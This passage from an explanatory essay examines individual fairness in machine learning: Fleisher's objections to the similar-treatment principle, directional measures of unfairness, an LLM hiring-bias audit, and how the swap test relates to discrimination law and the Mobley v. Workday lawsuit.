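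The same neighbour links roughly doubled both gaps on the Adult data. The paper's overall summary doesn't show this, because its reported averages over all the datasets are the German Credit results alone. Group links reduced both gaps on Adult, but they made the model less accurate than one that predicts a low income for everyone, which would be right about 75% of the time. The model may have reduced the gaps by giving nearly everyone the same prediction.

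On COMPAS, neither version changed either gap by much more than one point. The models there were about 95% accurate, far above the roughly 65% that is usual for this task, so one of the features probably contained information about the outcome itself.

Pérez-Peralta and colleagues also looked for the best compromises among all the settings they tried. On German Credit, giving up 2% of accuracy reduced both gaps by a third. On Adult, reducing the gap between groups by a third lowered accuracy by 4% and widened the neighbour gap by only 1%. In both cases, greater parity mainly reduced accuracy and hardly harmed individual fairness. However, the neighbour gap is an average over people, and it doesn't show how many applicants would get a different decision if they belonged to the other group.

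## Is similar treatment enough to make decisions fair?

A model could treat similar people alike, under a metric that everyone accepts, and still make unfair decisions. Dwork and colleagues presented similar treatment as a principle that captures fairness. In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (2021), the philosopher Will Fleisher gives four reasons why similar treatment can't serve as a definition of fairness. He thinks researchers should still use it as one test among several.

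### Treating everyone equally badly

Fleisher imagines a college whose software recommends rejecting every applicant. This satisfies the Lipschitz condition under every metric, but applicants who would have done well at the college can still rightly complain.

In his second example, a court's risk scores treat similar defendants alike until the developers add the same large amount to everyone's score. If *f*(*x*) is the original score and *c* is the addition, the difference between two defendants is

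(*f*(*x*) + *c*) − (*f*(*y*) + *c*) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*).

Adding the same amount to every defendant's risk score doesn't change the differences between scores, so the new scores satisfy the condition whenever the old ones did. But every defendant now looks more dangerous for no reason.

A decision can also be arbitrary without being bad for everyone. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (Cerbone, 2021) discusses a puzzle from Cynthia Dwork about an interviewer who picks a letter at random and rejects everyone whose name begins with it. If all 26 letters are equally likely, Anna and Bella each have a 1/26 chance of rejection, so the condition holds. If the interviewer instead rejects names beginning with A because he dislikes the letter, Anna is certain to be rejected and the condition fails under any sensible metric. Dwork asks whether the difference matters,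 since her parents' choice of the name Anna was also a kind of lottery.

Fleisher knows of no attempt to show that similar treatment is sufficient for fairness. The best reply is that similar treatment is one necessary test, and that other requirements deal with these examples. Dwork and colleagues also let the lender minimise its own losses, which discourages it from refusing everybody. That safeguard is weaker in Fleisher's court example, where the people in charge may lose nothing when the scores are too high.

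An auditor can also judge each decision on its own. *Non-Comparative Fairness for Human-Auditing and Its Relation to Traditional Fairness Notions* (2021) gives the example of an auditor who thinks that anyone with no debts and reasonable collateral must get a loan. A lender that refuses everyone fails this test if even one such person applies.

The paper also proves that if an auditor judges similar people similarly, a model that stays close to the auditor's judgements must do so too. Suppose the auditor's judgements of similar people differ by less than δ, and the model's outcome is always within ε of the auditor's. The model's outcomes for two similar people then differ by less than 2ε + δ, because each outcome can be off by at most ε. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 0.09. The reverse doesn't hold, since a model can treat similar people alike and still be far from the auditor's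 judgement about all of them.

Similar treatment may not always be necessary for fairness either. Fleisher cites Johnson and Jordan, who point out that a distance-based rule for treating like cases alike would forbid a minimum driving age. Someone one day too young for a licence hardly differs from someone just old enough, yet most people accept the cut-off. Fleisher's conclusion allows for such cases, because he treats a clear violation as evidence that decisions are unfair, and passing the test as evidence of fairness that other findings can outweigh.

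Binns adds that individual fairness doesn't fully treat people as individuals. What he calls individual justice would require a decision-maker to assess each person's own qualities without generalising from others. A lender that refuses everyone with less than two years' credit history treats those applicants alike, but it judges a reliable new borrower by how other new borrowers behaved.

### A metric that copies prejudice

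Someone has to supply the metric, and several researchers have proposed learning it from human arbiters. Fleisher's second objection is that arbiters may have implicit biases, meaning prejudices they aren't aware of. Consulting more arbiters removes random errors but not a bias they share.

Suppose a Black and a white applicant are really 0.2 apart. Each arbiter overestimates the distance by 0.1 on average, with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.2. Averaging the answers of 100 independent arbiters reduces the random error to about 0.02, but the average answer is still close to 0.3. A lender could then pass the test while giving the white applicant a chance of a loan 30 percentage points higher, though a correct metric would allow a gap of only 20. Ilvento's precaution of using the smallest distance any arbiter gives helps only if some arbiters don't share the bias.

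One reply is that all moral reasoning starts from human judgements. Arbiters could use reflective equilibrium, the method by which philosophers check their judgements about cases against general principles and revise whichever seem less secure.

Fleisher recommends using group statistics alongside individual fairness. A bias too small to notice in a single pair of applicants can add up to a visible gap in approval rates. He thinks group measures are less prone to implicit bias than learned metrics, though not immune. People can't tell from the gap alone whether the metric caused it, so they still have to investigate.

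### Deciding which differences matter

Fleisher's third objection is that choosing a metric already requires moral judgements about fairness. He compares two universities that use race to predict which applicants will succeed. The first trains its model on past decisions that favoured white applicants. Racism on campus makes Black students less likely to do well there, so the model is accurate when it predicts that white applicants are more likely to succeed.

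The second university adds points to Black applicants' test scores, because the test may be biased and these applicants typically have less access to test preparation. Under its metric, a Black applicant with a score of 1250 is close to a white applicant with 1400.

Each university can construct a metric under which its model satisfies the Lipschitz condition. Fleisher thinks the second university's practice is clearly better, even for someone who doubts that affirmative action is permissible, but nothing in the condition supports that judgment. People have to decide which uses of race are acceptable before they can say who is similar, so defining fairness as similar treatment is circular.

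The best reply is that similar treatment doesn't define fairness but can still be used to test a model. A metric can combine many separate moral judgements, and the condition can reveal where a model departs from them. In another of Fleisher's examples, two college applicants have similar grades and test scores and come from the same school, but one has a less wealthy family. The college has decided that wealth shouldn't count, so the distance between them is about 0.01. A model trained on past admissions gives them chances of 90% and 70%. The college had to decide for itself that wealth was irrelevant, but the comparison shows that its model uses wealth or something related to it.

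Fleisher finds this reply promising, but it leaves open who should make the judgements. Cerbone suggests an answer based on an early thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose rules together, knowing that the same rules will apply to all of them. Applicants who had agreed on a metric in this way would have a reason to accept its results, but real applicants seldom get the chance to agree on one.

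### Applicants who don't fit on one scale

Fleisher's last objection concerns values that have no common measure. An admissions committee has to choose between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. They have the same grades and the same SAT score, 1300, and the committee can't decide. It then learns that Claire has retaken the test and scored 1320, and it still can't decide. If the two had been exactly equal before, the extra 20 points should have decided it in Claire's favor.

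Fleisher argues that no metric can represent this situation. He takes the committee's indecision to mean that Bridget is almost no distance from either version of Claire, say 0.01. But the committee clearly prefers the Claire with 1320 to the Claire with 1300, so those two must be further apart, say 0.05. In a metric, the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third, but here the detour through Bridget is 0.02 and the direct distance is 0.05.

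Dwork and colleagues note that their basic definition doesn't need this rule, although several of their proofs do. Fleisher answers that any single number would still misrepresent values that people can't trade against each other. He also considers ranking people by similarity without numbers, which would avoid the problem but constrain the college much less.

A stronger reply is that Fleisher is too quick to infer that two applicants are similar because the college can't decide between them. Bridget and Claire have quite different strengths, so a metric could put them 0.5 apart. The two versions of Claire could then be 0.05 apart without breaking the rule about detours. But the condition would also let the college give Bridget a 90% chance and Claire a 40% chance, even though the college has no view about who is better.

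If the college finds that unacceptable, it can keep Bridget's chances within one percentage point of Claire's in both versions. Claire's extra 20 points could then improve her chances by at most two percentage points, which seems a minor drawback. The drawback would be greater if the committee were just as undecided for any score between 1200 and 1400, because Claire's chances would have to stay almost the same across that range.

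### Saying who was harmed

A test of individual fairness is more useful if it identifies who has a complaint. Ben-David and colleagues argue that any notion of individual fairness should compare people, that a finite amount of evidence should be enough to show any violation, and that unfairness should have a direction, so that it is clear which person was treated unfairly.

One pair of similar people who receive different decisions is enough to prove that a model violates individual fairness, but no finite list of decisions can prove a gap in approval rates across an unlimited population. A large sample can only make such a gap very likely.

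The ordinary Lipschitz condition is symmetric. Suppose that A has a 60% chance of a loan, B has a 45% chance, and the distance between them is 0.1. Their chances differ by 0.15, which is 0.05 more than the condition allows. Swapping A and B in the formula gives the same result, so it doesn't show that B lost out.

The condition allows a model to reverse its ranking, a weakness that Räz (2023) also identifies in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*. If a lender replaces every approval chance *p* with 1 − *p*, the differences between people's chances stay the same size. A rule that met the condition while favouring the most reliable borrowers would still meet it after the change, even though it would now favour the least reliable.

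To give unfairness a direction, Ben-David and colleagues suggest ordering the possible decisions, for example by ranking approval above refusal. A simple way to use such an order is to measure *x*'s complaint against *y* as

max(*p*(*y*) − *p*(*x*) − *d*(*x*, *y*), 0).

B's complaint against A is then 0.60 − 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.05, and A has no complaint against B. One precedent for this idea is *FairSight* (2019), which presents a tool for examining rankings. The tool compares each person's rank with those of her four nearest neighbours and uses a signed score to show whether she is advantaged or disadvantaged.

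Ben-David and colleagues use direction to compare classifiers that are all somewhat unfair, and to measure how harm is spread across groups. In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini had more discordant pairs than GPT-3.5-turbo, so a count without direction makes the older model look fairer. But the newer model harmed Black-named candidates slightly less often (in 3.6% of pairs, compared with 4.0%) and White-named candidates about twice as often (3.8%, compared with 1.8%). An employer that wanted to harm as few people as possible would choose GPT-3.5-turbo, while one that wanted the harm split evenly between the groups would choose GPT-5.4-mini. Some of these differences may be due to chance.

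Each discordant pair also identifies a particular candidate who could ask for a review. A gap between group averages doesn't do that.

Direction works only if people agree which outcome is better. Almost every applicant prefers a loan to a refusal, but two equally qualified people may want to see advertisements for different jobs. In *Preference-Informed Fairness*, Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019) point out that treating such people alike can give them outcomes they like less. They allow different treatment as long as each person likes their own outcome at least as much as some outcome the ordinary condition would permit.

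### The swap test and discrimination law

Ben-David and colleagues hope evidence about individuals could also be useful in law. American law has two main theories of discrimination. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification.

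European Union law makes a similar distinction. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably, on grounds of race or ethnic origin, than another person is or would be treated in a comparable situation. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Other directives use similar definitions for traits such as sex, age and disability.

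The swap test most resembles disparate treatment and direct discrimination. Wu and colleagues equate individual unfairness with disparate treatment. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a ruling about hiring software, the federal judge Rita Lin listed what a claimant must show:

1. She belongs to a protected group.
2. She was qualified for the job.
3. The employer's decision harmed her.
4. The employer treated similar people outside her group better, or other circumstances suggest discrimination.

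The fourth item is close to the principle of individual fairness, and the word "better" adds a direction, which a symmetric distance lacks. But the swap test differs from disparate treatment in several ways.

The most important difference is intent. A discriminatory pair shows that a model responds to race, but not that anyone intended it to. Lin held that a company's awareness of its software's harmful effects isn't enough to show intent. A company that deliberately gave its model a field for race would probably find intent harder to deny. European law doesn't require proof of intent for direct discrimination, so the swap test fits it better. The European test also covers how someone "would" have been treated, so the comparison can be with a hypothetical person.

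The swap test can also miss deliberate discrimination. Lin discussed a hypothetical software company that knowingly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Changing only a race field would leave every decision the same, so the software would pass. Lin nevertheless treated this as intentional discrimination for which someone should be liable.

In other cases, the swap test finds violations where nobody has a legal claim. It counts unqualified applicants and invented ones whom no employer has turned down. It also flags every use of age, although EU law lets employers justify some differences in treatment based on age.

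Disparate impact and indirect discrimination are closer to group fairness. An American claimant has to identify a specific practice and show that it causes a significant disparity. According to the law review article *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, the employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business, but the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would have served it as well with less harm to the group. Where many models are about equally accurate, as in the experiments by Marx and colleagues, such an alternative may well exist.

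Under these steps, a justified gap is legal, so the law doesn't require statistical parity. *From Laws to Algorithms* (Iritie and Lenders, 2024) discusses a 2021 proposal by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell to use conditional demographic parity in European law. This measure compares groups only among people who are alike in some legitimate respect. Berkeley's graduate admissions, for example, would satisfy it if choice of department counts as legitimate, because the gap between men and women disappeared within departments.

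A lender that closes a gap in approval rates by using a different threshold for each race can fix one legal problem and create another. Applicants who lose out as a result may have a claim of disparate treatment.

### The Workday case

The first broad American lawsuit over AI hiring software relies mainly on disparate impact. In 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday, which supplies software for screening job applications. According to the summary of his complaint by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

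Workday argued that it only sells software and that the laws on employers don't cover it. In July 2024, Lin ruled that it could be liable as an agent of its customers, because they had allegedly given it the job of rejecting candidates. She allowed Mobley's disparate impact claims about race, age and disability to proceed, but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. He may ask to restore those claims if evidence of intent emerges.

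In 2025 the court let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that President Trump had recently ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in enforcing civil rights law. That order didn't end Mobley's private lawsuit. Workday then argued that job applicants can't bring disparate impact claims about age, a position two federal appeals courts have taken. HR Dive reported that Workday lost on this point in March 2026.

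On June 22, 2026, Lin rejected most of Workday's attempt to dismiss newer parts of the case, which by then had four named plaintiffs. She held that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants and jobs outside the state because Workday allegedly runs its screening from its California headquarters. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

One of the surviving claims alleges that the software can infer illness from proxies such as medical leave or gaps in employment, and that it disproportionately screens out people who show them. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that Lin decided only that the plaintiffs could add this allegation. She hasn't ruled on whether Workday's software discriminates against anyone.

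Workday denies the claims. It told Reuters that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability" (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). If this is true, the software passes a swap test on those traits. But passing the test doesn't answer a disparate impact claim, since qualifications can be proxies for those traits. Mobley's résumé shows that he graduated from Morehouse, a historically Black college, in 1995, and he alleges that software can infer race and age from such details.

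An expert could instead swap Morehouse for a comparable college, or 1995 for a later year, and run the same application again. If the score rose, that would help show what causes a disparity, which the plaintiffs have to prove. They would still need statistics on many applicants to show that the disparity exists.
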